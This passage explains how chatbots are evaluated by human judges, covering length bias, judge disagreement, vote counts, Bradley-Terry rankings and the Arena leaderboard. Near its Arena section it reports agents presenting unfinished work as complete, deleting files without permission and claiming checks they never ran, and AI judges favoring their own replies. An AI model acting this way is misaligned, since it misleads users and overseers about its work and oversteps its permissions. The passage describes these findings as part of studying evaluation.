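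Judges who read a whole conversation may also be reacting to different parts of it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three people rated conversations of about 20 messages between other people and a bot. The raters agreed little on any quality they rated (Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25 for each). The researchers attributed this partly to personal taste and partly to judges focusing on different messages.

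This could explain conflicting results about how sensitive ACUTE-Eval is. Li and colleagues found it somewhat more sensitive than ratings. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it showed significant differences in eight pairings of speakers, while ratings from an earlier study showed them in six. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) found the reverse with four newer bots and much longer conversations, averaging 30 turns counting both speakers. It compared all six pairs of bots on eight qualities, for 48 tests per method. Choosing between conversations produced 6 significant differences, rating each conversation 18, and rating every reply 26.

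Part of the reason is that Finch and colleagues had only 32 votes for each pair of bots. A vote carries less information than a rating, and with 32 votes and no ties, a bot has to win 23 to be significantly ahead. Two conversations of this length also contain about 60 messages, which is a lot to remember when deciding which bot was more consistent.

Finch and colleagues separated more pairs of bots when they asked judges a narrow yes-or-no question about every reply. Asking whether a reply contradicted something the bot had said earlier separated five of the six pairs, while asking which of two conversations was more consistent separated only one. However, their recommended set of questions takes about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with about 4 minutes for the side-by-side comparison.

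### The pull of length

Longer replies win votes. Roller and colleagues showed this by changing almost nothing but reply length. BlenderBot tends to end its replies early, so they prevented it from ending a reply before it reached a minimum length. Judges then compared self-chats of the 2.7-billion-parameter bot with and without this rule, casting about 140 votes for each minimum.

| Minimum reply length | Win rate over the same bot with no minimum |
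|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

Setting a minimum reply length doesn't change what the bot has learned, but it had a similar effect in chats with people. With a 20-token minimum, BlenderBot's replies averaged 21 tokens and it beat Meena in 75% of comparisons on engagingness. Without the minimum, its replies averaged 9.5 tokens, slightly fewer than Meena's 10.4, and the two bots tied at 50%, so BlenderBot's entire lead on this question depended on the minimum. Against Google employees, removing the minimum cut BlenderBot's win rate from 49% to 21%.

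The judges weren't necessarily wrong to prefer longer replies. A bot that answers every message in five words is dull, and Roller and colleagues argue that a longer reply can offer more information and show more interest in the partner, though they warn that a bot whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not listen. The judges also weren't simply rewarding the longest text, since a minimum reply length of 40 tokens did no better than one of 20.

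Judges in these comparisons preferred longer replies, although Roller and colleagues point out that a bot might do well to keep its replies short, because it then has fewer chances to expose its failings. Either the longer replies contained few additional errors, or judges missed the errors or minded them less than dullness.

The layout affects how much reply length influences people's judgments. Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison between BlenderBot with and without its minimum reply length, using all five methods and three questions. When people saw the two bots' replies or conversations side by side, the version with longer replies won 73% to 85% of the time. When they rated one bot at a time, the corresponding figures were 52% to 65%.

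Win rates calculated from ratings tend to be pulled towards 50%, because individual ratings vary so much. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since BlenderBot's win rate for humanness, calculated this way, was as high as 73% against the bot without conversational training.

A side-by-side comparison may exaggerate how much length matters to users if differences in length stand out more when the texts are next to each other. Someone who uses one chatbot doesn't see a rival's longer reply beside it, and may be happy with the short one. A few people in the study preferred shorter replies even when they saw both, and described them as "simple", "short" or "direct". They also gave shorter reasons for their choices, averaging 7.7 words, against 8.9 for people who chose the bot with longer replies.

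Length has a weaker effect when replies differ in many ways at once. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that when people chose between two replies, the chosen one was only slightly longer on average, and length alone could not reliably predict the choice. BlenderBot's minimum length more than doubled the length of its replies while leaving the rest of the system unchanged, so that result shows how strongly length can affect choices, but not how much it matters in a typical comparison.

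Separating length from quality is difficult even in an experiment designed for it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the version designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then collected 300 more judgements after reversing which version was longer. They caution that this still does not isolate a bias towards length. A longer text may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to meet a word count may change its quality.

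### Who judges

Judges who will do the work properly can be hard to recruit. Before their 2022 study, Finch and colleagues tried out students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators from the company SurgeHQ on the narrow questions about each reply. After two weeks, only the professionals had finished judging five sample conversations. Few students had taken part, and few Mechanical Turk workers had passed the training. The professionals earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, which may explain some of the difference.

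Even conscientious judges may reach different conclusions depending on their background and whether they took part in the chat. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups judge the same collection of conversations:

- 46 students who had talked with the bots themselves
- 8 students who only read the conversations
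- 32 professional annotators
- 3 chatbot developers, who had not worked on any of the bots

Each group rated single conversations and chose between pairs, using the same eight qualities.

The groups often disagreed on individual pairs. When the question was which conversation was better overall, Krippendorff's alpha between groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.40. When the question was which bot was more consistent, the students who had talked with the bots and the annotators who read the same conversations agreed hardly more than by chance (alpha 0.01). Some of this disagreement is not due to differences between the groups, because members of the same group often disagreed too.

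Disagreement about single pairs may not change which bot wins, since individual quirks can cancel out over many votes. Finch and colleagues therefore also compared how large a gap each group saw between the bots. They expressed the gaps as effect sizes to put them on a common scale. For win rates, an effect size of 0.2 is roughly the gap between 50% and 60%, and 0.4 is roughly the gap between 50% and 70%.

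When judges gave ratings, the gaps the two student groups and the annotators found between chatbots rarely differed by more than 0.2. The differences were larger when judges made pairwise choices. Finch and colleagues conclude that ratings are more robust to a change of judges and therefore recommend them. But three of the four groups made at most half as many pairwise choices as ratings, which weakens this conclusion. With less data, two groups' results differ more by chance, even if the groups would agree in the long run.

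The developers stood out most. On many qualities, especially in pairwise choices, the gaps they saw between bots differed from those other groups saw by more than 0.4. They agreed with the other groups about individual conversations at least as well as those groups agreed with one another, but they saw bigger differences between the bots. People who build chatbots probably know what typical faults look like and notice them sooner, or find them more annoying. There were only three developers, so their personal tastes could also have produced the result.

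A company that has its own engineers judge its bots may therefore see an improvement that its customers would barely notice. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to learn what ordinary people think. But developers' greater sensitivity is an advantage when the aim is to find faults that ordinary people overlook.

Taking part in the chat has advantages and drawbacks for a judge. On consistency, the annotators and the students who only read the conversations had the closest results. Finch and colleagues think that people who did not take part can judge such factual matters with more detachment. This is compatible with Smith and colleagues' results, which concern a different fault and suggest that people who take part are better at noticing a reply that ignores what they have just said.

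The judges' age can also matter. In Petrova and colleagues' comparison of 28 assistants, an assistant's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked assistants had nearly equal scores, so a small change in votes could move one by several places. Still, a team that recruited mostly young judges could have declared a winner that older users would not have chosen.

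## From votes to a ranking: sample size, scores and public voting sites

After judges vote, researchers must work out whether the winner's lead could be due to chance. If they compared more than two chatbots, they also need a way to combine the results into a ranking.

### How many votes are enough

If two bots are equally good and judges cast 140 votes, the votes behave like 140 tosses of a fair coin. Each bot gets 70 on average, but one will often get 75 or more by chance. A binomial test calculates how often two equal bots would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers conventionally call the difference significant.

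With 140 votes, a bot needs 83 wins, or 59%, to pass this test. Roller and colleagues collected about this many votes for each minimum reply length they tried with BlenderBot. The 52% win rate for a 5-token minimum could easily be luck. Two equally good bots would produce a win rate as high as the 68% for a 10-token minimum less than once in 10,000 experiments of this size.

The more votes there are, the smaller the lead a bot needs, but four times as many votes only halve it.

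| Votes | Wins needed for significance | Win rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23 | 72% |
| 140 | 83 | 59% |
| 300 | 168 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 51% |

A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that the bots are equal. If judges in general would choose a bot 59% of the time, a sample of 140 votes gives a significant result only about half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 140 votes, they reach it only if the better bot's true win rate is about 62% or higher.

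The test also assumes that votes are independent. ACUTE-Eval helps to ensure this by showing each pair of conversations to only one judge. Running many tests makes false positives likely. Ten bots form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference by chance.

### Why rare errors get lost in the vote

Power calculations also show how hard it is to detect a weakness that seldom comes up. As an illustration, take two bots that are equally good except that one of them sometimes makes a certain error. Suppose the error appears in a share *e* of the pairs that judges read, and that a judge who reads such a pair picks the sound bot with probability *q*. In the remaining pairs the votes split evenly. The sound bot's win rate is then

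(1 − e) × 0.5 + e × q = 0.5 + e(q − 0.5)

A weakness loses a bot votes only if it shows up in the conversation, judges notice it, and they count it against the bot. The first condition determines *e*, and the other two determine *q*. If nobody notices the error, *q* is 0.5 and the error has no effect. If the error makes the reply more appealing, *q* is below 0.5 and the faulty bot gains votes.

The number of votes needed for 80% power at a true win rate *p* is approximately

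n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The table applies both formulas to three hypothetical cases.

| Pairs in which the error appears (e) | Chance that the judge then picks the sound bot (q) | Sound bot's win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 52% | about 4,900 |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | about 540 |
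| 60% | 90% | 74% | about 32 |

In the first case, judges reliably penalize the error, but it rarely appears. Researchers who design the conversations so that it appears in 60% of pairs need about 150 times fewer votes. In the second case, the error is common but judges mostly overlook it, so researchers need 17 times as many votes as they would with the better judges.

Collecting 4,900 votes is possible, but researchers couldn't conclude from a 52% win rate that the error was the cause, because slightly longer replies could have the same effect. The calculation also assumes that the bots are otherwise equal. If the faulty bot is more charming and wins 55% of the pairs in which no error appears, the sound bot's overall win rate in the first case drops to 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 90% = 47%. With 4,900 votes, researchers would very probably find a statistically significant preference for the faulty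 bot.

### Turning pairs into a ranking

To rank several bots, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each bot a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of one bot beating another depends only on their strengths:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose bot A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 60 to 30, and A beats C by 75 to 25. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 3/(3+2) is 60%, 2/(2+1) is 67% and 3/(3+1) is 75%.

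Software finds the strengths by repeated correction. Design Arena, a public voting site that uses the model, describes one way to do this. Every bot starts with a strength of 1. For each bot, the program divides the number of votes between it and each opponent by the sum of their two strengths, then adds up the results. The bot's new strength is its number of wins divided by this total. Bot A has 135 wins, so its first new strength is 135 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35. B gets 1.05 and C gets 0.58. The program repeats the calculation with the new values and rescales them so that they don't drift. In this example they settle at a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. Design Arena stops when the strengths change by less than 0.0001 or after 200 rounds.

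Voting sites usually convert strengths into ratings like those of chess players, using the formula 400 × log₁₀(strength). C gets a rating of 0, B gets 120 and A gets 191. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so a site can add 1,000 to every rating. If two bots are 70 points apart, the stronger one should win 60% of the votes. A gap of 191 points raises that to 75%, which was BlenderBot's win rate against Meena.

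The model can also predict results between bots that nobody has compared. Even without votes between A and C, it would predict from their results against B that A should win 75% of the time. This is useful for sites with hundreds of bots, where some pairs are rarely compared.

However, a single number per bot can hide voters' preferences between bots. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. The model gives all three the same strength and predicts a tie in every pair, although none tied. Such votes could arise if A is funnier than B, B is more knowledgeable than C, and C is a better listener than A.

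Real comparisons can come close to this. In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) compared three simple bots, two trained on Twitter and one on film subtitles. The first Twitter bot, CakeChat, was significantly better than the second. The subtitle bot did somewhat better than CakeChat, so it should have beaten the second Twitter bot easily, but the two came out equal. Chance may explain part of this, since the subtitle bot's lead over CakeChat was not quite significant. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that two bots trained on the same kind of text may be easier to compare directly.

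Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) compared ten chatbots head to head in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* and found that the choice of ranking method matters too. Usually three crowdworkers judged each pair of replies to a prompt, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The study used four sets of single prompts, including tweets and lines from films, and a fifth set with three turns of conversation. It cost about $1,300 in total.

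BlenderBot and DialoGPT were generally the best of the bots. On a set of 200 handwritten prompts, most of them questions, BlenderBot ranked first by the number of opponents it beat, ahead of even two sets of human replies. But it ranked fifth under the Bradley–Terry model and fourth under TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rank Xbox players. Counting beaten opponents gives a bot as much credit for winning 51% of votes as for winning 90%, while the other two methods take the margin into account.

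Careless workers can also change a close result. On the same prompts, BlenderBot lost to a much simpler bot by 2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues reread the votes and found 54 for the clearly worse reply, all cast by seven workers who were apparently guessing.

Agreement between workers was low throughout, with kappas between 0.1 and 0.5. Many differences between bots were still statistically significant, because random disagreements cancel out over enough votes.

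### Which prompts separate two bots

Some prompts, such as "Hi!", do little to separate two bots. Sedoc and Ungar measured how well each prompt distinguishes bots using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the quality of exam questions at the same time. They treated each pair of bots as a student and each prompt as an exam question.

Three crowdworkers compared the two bots' replies to each prompt. The score was the number of votes for the second bot minus the number for the first, so it ranged from −3 to 3. The model gives the probability that the score is at least *c*:

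P(score ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − b)))

Here θ is how much better the second bot is, and *b* is how much better it must be before a score of at least *c* is more likely than not. The prompt's discrimination, α, is how sharply the votes change with the difference in quality. If θ exceeds *b* by 1, the probability of a score of at least *c* is 88% for a prompt with an α of 2, but only 55% for one with an α of 0.2.

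Sedoc and Ungar applied this to 20 comparisons that all used the same 200 handwritten prompts. They found the most discriminating prompts using 19 comparisons, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated the process for each comparison. The best 100 prompts measured the difference between two bots as precisely as all 200, while 100 random prompts were significantly less precise. With another set of 1,000 prompts from films, they could keep just 150 with almost no loss.

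The best prompts also depended on how good the bots were. "My name is David. What is my name?" can separate a weak bot from a better one, but two strong bots will both answer correctly. Separating them takes a harder question, such as "What is the purpose of being intelligent?" That question is useless for comparing two weak bots if one says it doesn't know and the other says it isn't sure. Other prompts are uninformative however good the bots are. For example, almost any reply is acceptable after the exchange "Was this useful to you?", "Yes" and "Ok".

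This can raise *e* in the dilution formula, because judges spend their time on prompts where the bots' replies differ in ways they care about. But a prompt's discrimination depends entirely on the votes. Suppose one bot invents a statute when asked about medieval tax law, and no judge notices. The votes split evenly, so the model classes the prompt as uninformative and drops it. Selecting prompts this way makes an evaluation more sensitive to differences judges already notice, but it can remove prompts where bots make errors that judges miss.

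### Arena, where the public votes

Users choose the prompts on Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes.

On Arena, a user types any prompt, receives replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. The site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even if the user stays in the same chat.

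Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Some chatbots appear more often than others, particularly new and leading ones, so Arena weights the votes to correct for this. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a chatbot joins the ranking.

The voter is therefore the person who asked the question, and often wants the answer. That makes Arena's conversations more varied and practical than the short open chats researchers used for BlenderBot, but the voter may not be able to tell whether an answer is true.

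The top scores are precise and close together. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By late November, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

Leaving ties aside, a 7-point lead means the first model should beat the second in 51% of votes. Even the model in 22nd place, Kimi K3, was only 39 points behind the leader and should beat it in 44% of votes. Ranking the models in a long list makes these differences look larger than they are.

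In the November ranking, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 also tied with its older Claude Opus 4.6, at 1503 points each. Users may like the two equally, or the new model may be better on too few prompts to affect its score much. If a new model wins 90% of the votes on 5% of prompts and half of the votes on the rest, its overall win rate is 52%, which is a lead of 14 points. A model could therefore improve greatly at difficult work and barely move in a ranking based mostly on easier requests.

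Because voters respond to length and formatting, Arena also adjusts its scores for style. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model, such as how much longer one reply is than the other and how many headings, lists and bold phrases each contains. In simplified form, the adjusted model is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + β × x)))

where θ is the logarithm of a model's strength, *x* is the difference in style between the two replies, and β is how strongly voters respond to that difference. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code that the site released for calculating its rankings, includes an extension of this kind.

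Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one usually writes longer replies and wins 60% of the votes for that reason alone. An unadjusted ranking puts it 70 points ahead. The adjusted statistical model can estimate the effect of length from all the battles on the site, including those in which the usually briefer chatbot wrote the longer reply, and subtract that effect from the score.

The adjustment assumes that the benefit of length is a matter of style. If a longer reply is better because it includes a useful warning, the model may lose credit for the warning. The adjustment also corrects only for features that Arena measures.

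### Private tests and Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental" version, different from the one Meta released for download. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to change its rules and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

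The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the fall of 30 places doesn't measure only how much a developer can gain by pleasing voters. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model from the one people had voted for.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader criticism of the site. They found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

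They also argued that the companies received unequal amounts of data from the site. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In one of their experiments, training on data from the site more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from the site's prompts.

Arena replied that a company that submits fewer models for testing has not been treated unfairly, and that Arena publishes a score only for the version a company releases. It still offers private testing, and argues in its FAQ that this benefits the public because companies test many versions anyway and Arena lets ordinary users influence which one they choose.

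Under the April 2026 policy, every developer may test several versions before release, as far as Arena's system allows. Developers may withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. When a developer releases a model it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. If a developer wants a score published just before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

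New votes solve one problem with private testing, which is that a version can score too high by luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. Judging by Arena's reported margins in September 2026, a score based on 1,000 votes would have a margin of about 26 points either way. The luckiest of the 27 versions would, on average, score about 26 points too high. In November 2026, that was enough to lift a model from 22nd place to third. If Arena then collects tens of thousands of new votes, the lucky version's score falls back to its true level.

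But the 27 versions may also differ in how much Arena's voters like them, and new votes from similar users will show the same difference. This is fine if the winning version is more useful. If it won because it is chattier or more flattering, the company has used the private tests to find the style that voters reward.

Outsiders can only partly check Arena's rankings. Arena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, but it reports private test results only to the models' developers. It also shares conversations from those tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

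Arena has a financial interest in good relations with these companies. It sells an evaluation service, and its customers include AI developers that it also ranks. Annualized revenue from the service reached $100 million in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. These payments are not evidence that Arena favours its customers, but they make the unpublished tests harder to take on trust.

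### Measures beyond preference votes

In 2026, Arena began to publish rankings that do not depend on votes alone. One, launched in July, combines users' preferences with factual accuracy. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the system extracts individual claims from a reply, concentrates on those it can check on the web, and has several verifiers check each one.

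Arena labelled more than 2 million claims in this way, including over 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles. It then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to a mix of users' votes and factuality labels, with a default weight of 25% for factuality. Arena chose this weight to make it hard for a model to reach the top if it has poor accuracy, or if it makes no false claims but is unhelpful.

This changes the second and third conditions, because a false claim can lower a model's score even if the user didn't notice it or didn't mind. The first condition still applies, because the system can only check claims that come up in users' conversations. The 25% weight is a judgement about how much accuracy should matter, and a hospital might reasonably want a higher one. Arena warns that the checking is very pedantic and may penalize errors that make no difference to the user.

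Later in July, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an automatic score while it waits for human votes. This saves time, but AI judges can introduce a new bias. In September, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own replies 70% more often than humans did.

For agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search and code, Arena does without pairwise votes. It assigns a model to each session at random and compares the outcomes with those of other models. Arena originally combined five measures:

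- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained
- whether the agent corrected its mistakes when the user pointed them out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

Arena updated these measures in November 2026. The last two of the original five come from records of what the agent did, so they can reveal faults that users never see. The first three depend on the user. Arena found that agents occasionally "bluffed", its term for presenting unfinished work as complete. A user who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success.

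The company launched the Arena Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, to measure this kind of behaviour. It covers 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions. According to IT之家's report on Arena's October 2026 funding round, it checks whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task.

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. In the full preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

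## Whether short chats on light topics bring weaknesses out

Judges cannot penalize a weakness that does not come up in the chat. Roller and colleagues, who developed BlenderBot, suspected that this helped their bot tie with humans, at 49% to 51%, because they found it easy to provoke the bot into factual errors. When they asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described an Italian footballer. It called Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, an American singer.

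Such errors were fairly rare in the chats with crowdworkers, though in one the bot wrongly claimed that two survival games had the same makers. Roller and colleagues attributed the rarity to the procedure. After the opening "Hi!", the speakers mostly get to know each other, and the chats are rarely long enough to go deeper into a subject. BlenderBot also tended to switch topics before it got into difficulty.

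Only the tie was measured. Roller and colleagues did not count the errors in either kind of chat, so the contrast between them is an impression, and the explanation is a belief. BlenderBot may instead have usually been right about the things people like to chat about, such as dogs and cooking. If so, short chats would fairly show how well it does with people who chat about those topics, and would be misleading only about how it does with users who have harder questions.

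Roller and colleagues also describe faults that have little to do with facts. The table lists what would probably expose each one.

| Fault | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | Calling an AI researcher a footballer | A question about something specific |
| Shallow understanding | Claiming to get a pun about hay and Harvard | Asking the bot to explain it |
| Forgetting | Asking about pets after hearing about the partner's dog | A partner who returns to earlier subjects |
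| Copying the partner | Having a dog whenever the partner has one | Reading chats with several partners |
| Stock phrases | "Do you have any hobbies?" | Reading several chats |
| No memory between chats | Not recognising a returning user | A second chat |

A harder topic would help reveal the faults at the top of the table, but not those at the bottom. For example, a judge who reads "I have a dog too!" in a single chat has no reason to object and may well find it friendly.

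### A bot that reads Wikipedia

If these chats tested knowledge, a more knowledgeable bot should win more votes. Roller and colleagues built a version of BlenderBot that could read Wikipedia. At each turn, a program checked whether the reply needed outside knowledge and, if so, gave the bot one sentence from Wikipedia to use. This version identified Zaremba and Tobin correctly, but it did no better with judges.

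| Opponent and question | Win rate of the standard version | Win rate of the Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, engagingness | 49% | 47% |
| Meena, engagingness | 75% | 61% |
| Meena, humanness | 65% | 59% |

These comparisons are indirect, because evaluators compared each version with Meena and with humans but not with the other version. The 2-point difference against humans could easily be luck. The 14-point difference against Meena is less likely to be luck, and suggests that reading Wikipedia made the bot less appealing.

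Roller and colleagues give two reasons why the version that used knowledge did worse. The chats rarely called for deeper knowledge, and the bot sometimes used its knowledge unnecessarily or got it wrong. If the first were the only reason, the two versions should have done about equally well, so unnecessary or wrong facts probably lost votes too.

This makes the result weak evidence that shallow topics hide ignorance, since a bot that used Wikipedia clumsily could get the same result on any topic. An experiment described earlier is better evidence. When speakers had an assigned subject to discuss in depth, judges preferred a bot with access to Wikipedia over one without it in 67% of comparisons. However, the bots also differed, so the topic was not the only thing that changed.

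### Faults that no single chat reveals

To train the version of BlenderBot that avoids stock phrases, Roller and colleagues lowered the probability of any sequence of words that the bot used more often than people did. The table shows how often some of these phrases occurred in 100 chats with crowdworkers and in the same number of messages written by humans.

| Phrase | Standard version | Version trained against stock phrases | Humans |
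|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have" | 110 | 60 | 6 |
| "What do you" | 57 | 20 | 6 |
| "lot of fun" | 39 | 18 | 0 |
| "have any hobbies" | 34 | 22 | 0 |
| "That sounds like" | 36 | 37 | 0 |

The training worked for most phrases, but judges did not find the new version more engaging. It won 48% of comparisons with humans, while the standard version won 49%, and it beat Meena less often than the standard version did. In a direct comparison of the two versions' self-chats, the new version won 54% of 165 votes, which is compatible with a tie.

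Roller and colleagues believe that judges missed the improvement because the chats were short and judges assessed each one separately. The counts make this plausible. A phrase that occurs 110 times in 100 chats occurs about once per chat, and a judge is unlikely to mind one question that starts with "Do you have". Someone who chatted with the bot once a day would soon tire of the repetition, because at 34 occurrences per 100 chats, the bot would ask about their hobbies two or three times a week.

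The improvement may also have been too small to matter, since the new version still said "Do you have" ten times as often as humans did. The training may have made the bot worse in some other way that cancelled out the benefit. Many of these phrases also introduce questions about the partner, which judges may like.

Whichever reason is right, more judges would not help much if each still read only one chat per bot. The dilution formula shows how a rare error gets lost among many votes, but this fault is common and looks harmless in any single chat. A judge would have to read several chats with the same bot to notice it.

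### Chats of twice the length

In the 28-turn chats described earlier, the bot did not do significantly worse in the second half than in ordinary chats. It should have looked worse if ordinary chats were too short to reveal its weaknesses, so this is evidence that length alone does not explain why weaknesses stay hidden, at least for chats of this size.

But the comparison could not have revealed every fault that builds up over time, because judges saw only the second half of each long chat. If the bot said in its second message that it lived in Ohio and in its twelfth that it had never left Texas, they could not have noticed the contradiction.

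BlenderBot's short memory also limits what the experiment can show. The bot could use only the last 128 tokens of a conversation. Its own replies averaged about 21 tokens and its partners' messages about 16, so that limit covered roughly the last seven messages. By the end of a 14-turn chat, the beginning no longer fit. The bot therefore had about as much text to work from after 24 messages as after 12, and there was little reason for its replies to get steadily worse.

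Current assistants can take in far longer conversations than BlenderBot could, so they may start to fail at a very different point, or not at all within a typical chat. The BlenderBot result therefore doesn't show how long a test of a current model should be.

### What people do when told to chat about anything

Roller and colleagues also suspected the choice of topics. To find out what people talk about in these evaluations, Doğruöz and Skantze (2021) classified published chats from Google's evaluation of Meena in *How “open” are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* Two annotators labelled the first 50 chats between people and Meena and the first 50 between Google employees, using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, such as gossip, making plans, complaining and breaking bad news. Earlier researchers had compiled the list from the diaries of 48 university students, who recorded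 their conversations for a week.

Both annotators labelled 44 of the 50 chats with Meena as small talk, which the list defines as passing time and avoiding rudeness. They agreed that one chat was joking around and that two looked like attempts at a Turing test, where a person tries to tell whether they are talking to a machine. They disagreed about the other three.

The chats between employees were even more uniform, with 49 of 50 labelled as small talk. The employees knew they were talking to a person, so low expectations of a bot can't explain their small talk. Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that the cause is the set-up, in which two strangers have to talk without being told why.

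The label "small talk" describes a conversation's purpose, so the subject may still be hard. Two strangers at a bus stop can make small talk about black holes, but neither needs the right answer, and if one says something odd, the other will probably let it pass. Doğruöz and Skantze argue that small talk is the easiest kind of conversation for a bot for this reason, and because people tolerate sudden changes of topic.

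A later position paper, *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023), explains why inviting people to talk about anything leads to such a narrow range of conversations. People rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. This includes the reason for the conversation, which they use to judge what would be sensible to say. Human conversations vary because people talk in many specific situations, such as a doctor's appointment or an argument about the dishes. If researchers remove the situation to make the chat as open as possible, they also remove the source of that variety.

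Skantze and Doğruöz argue that assigning a topic is not enough to test a range of abilities. They give the example of Paris. If a partner describes a trip there, the bot mainly has to listen. If the partner asks what to see, it mainly has to know the city, and if the partner proposes planning a visit together, it mainly has to keep track of dates and decisions.

The argument applies best to chats that researchers arrange, because people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet already have a reason to talk to it.

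### Sixteen kinds of conversation

Doğruöz and Skantze also ran a small experiment with BlenderBot. One tester held 16 kinds of conversation with the bot and the same 16 with a human stranger. The kinds included small talk, asking for a favour, making a decision together and giving instructions. The tester kept pursuing each conversation's purpose even when the replies made no sense. The chats averaged 18 to 19 turns, apparently counting both speakers.

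In one conversation, the tester offered to teach BlenderBot to make lentil soup. It said it would love to learn, then asked whether the tester had a favourite recipe to share. When the tester pointed out that they had just discussed this, it apologised and asked what the tester's favourite soup recipe was. It later said it had pen and paper, but said no when the tester asked again whether it wanted the recipe. The human stranger took notes and asked how much tomato paste to use.

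Each of these BlenderBot replies would pass in small talk. They fail here because the tester was trying to complete a task, and the reader can see that it isn't getting done.

Five judges compared each pair of chats on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human). When asked whom they would prefer for a long conversation, they gave average scores of 3.0 for breaking bad news and for recent events, 1.2 for gossip and 0.0 for persuading. The average did not favour BlenderBot for any kind of conversation, although its replies were longer than the human's and longer replies often win votes.

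Doğruöz and Skantze contrast this with BlenderBot's tie with humans and conclude that its performance drops considerably outside small talk. Their figures give little support for that conclusion. The average was 1.8 for small talk and 1.9 for the other 15 kinds of conversation. For coherence, both averages were 2.2. Judges clearly preferred the human even in small talk, so the kind of conversation cannot explain why BlenderBot did so much worse here than in Facebook's evaluation.

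Something else about the experiment must have made the difference. The same tester pursued the same aim with the bot and the human, which makes the two chats easier to compare than chats with different partners and subjects. The tester also persisted when an ordinary partner might have followed the bot to a new topic. The tester knew which one was the bot and may have treated it differently without meaning to. The tester had only one chat of each kind with the bot and one with the human, so a single bad chat could determine a result.

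The experiment shows that a determined partner can make BlenderBot's faults obvious within about nine replies, but it doesn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the partner.

### Giving the partner an interest

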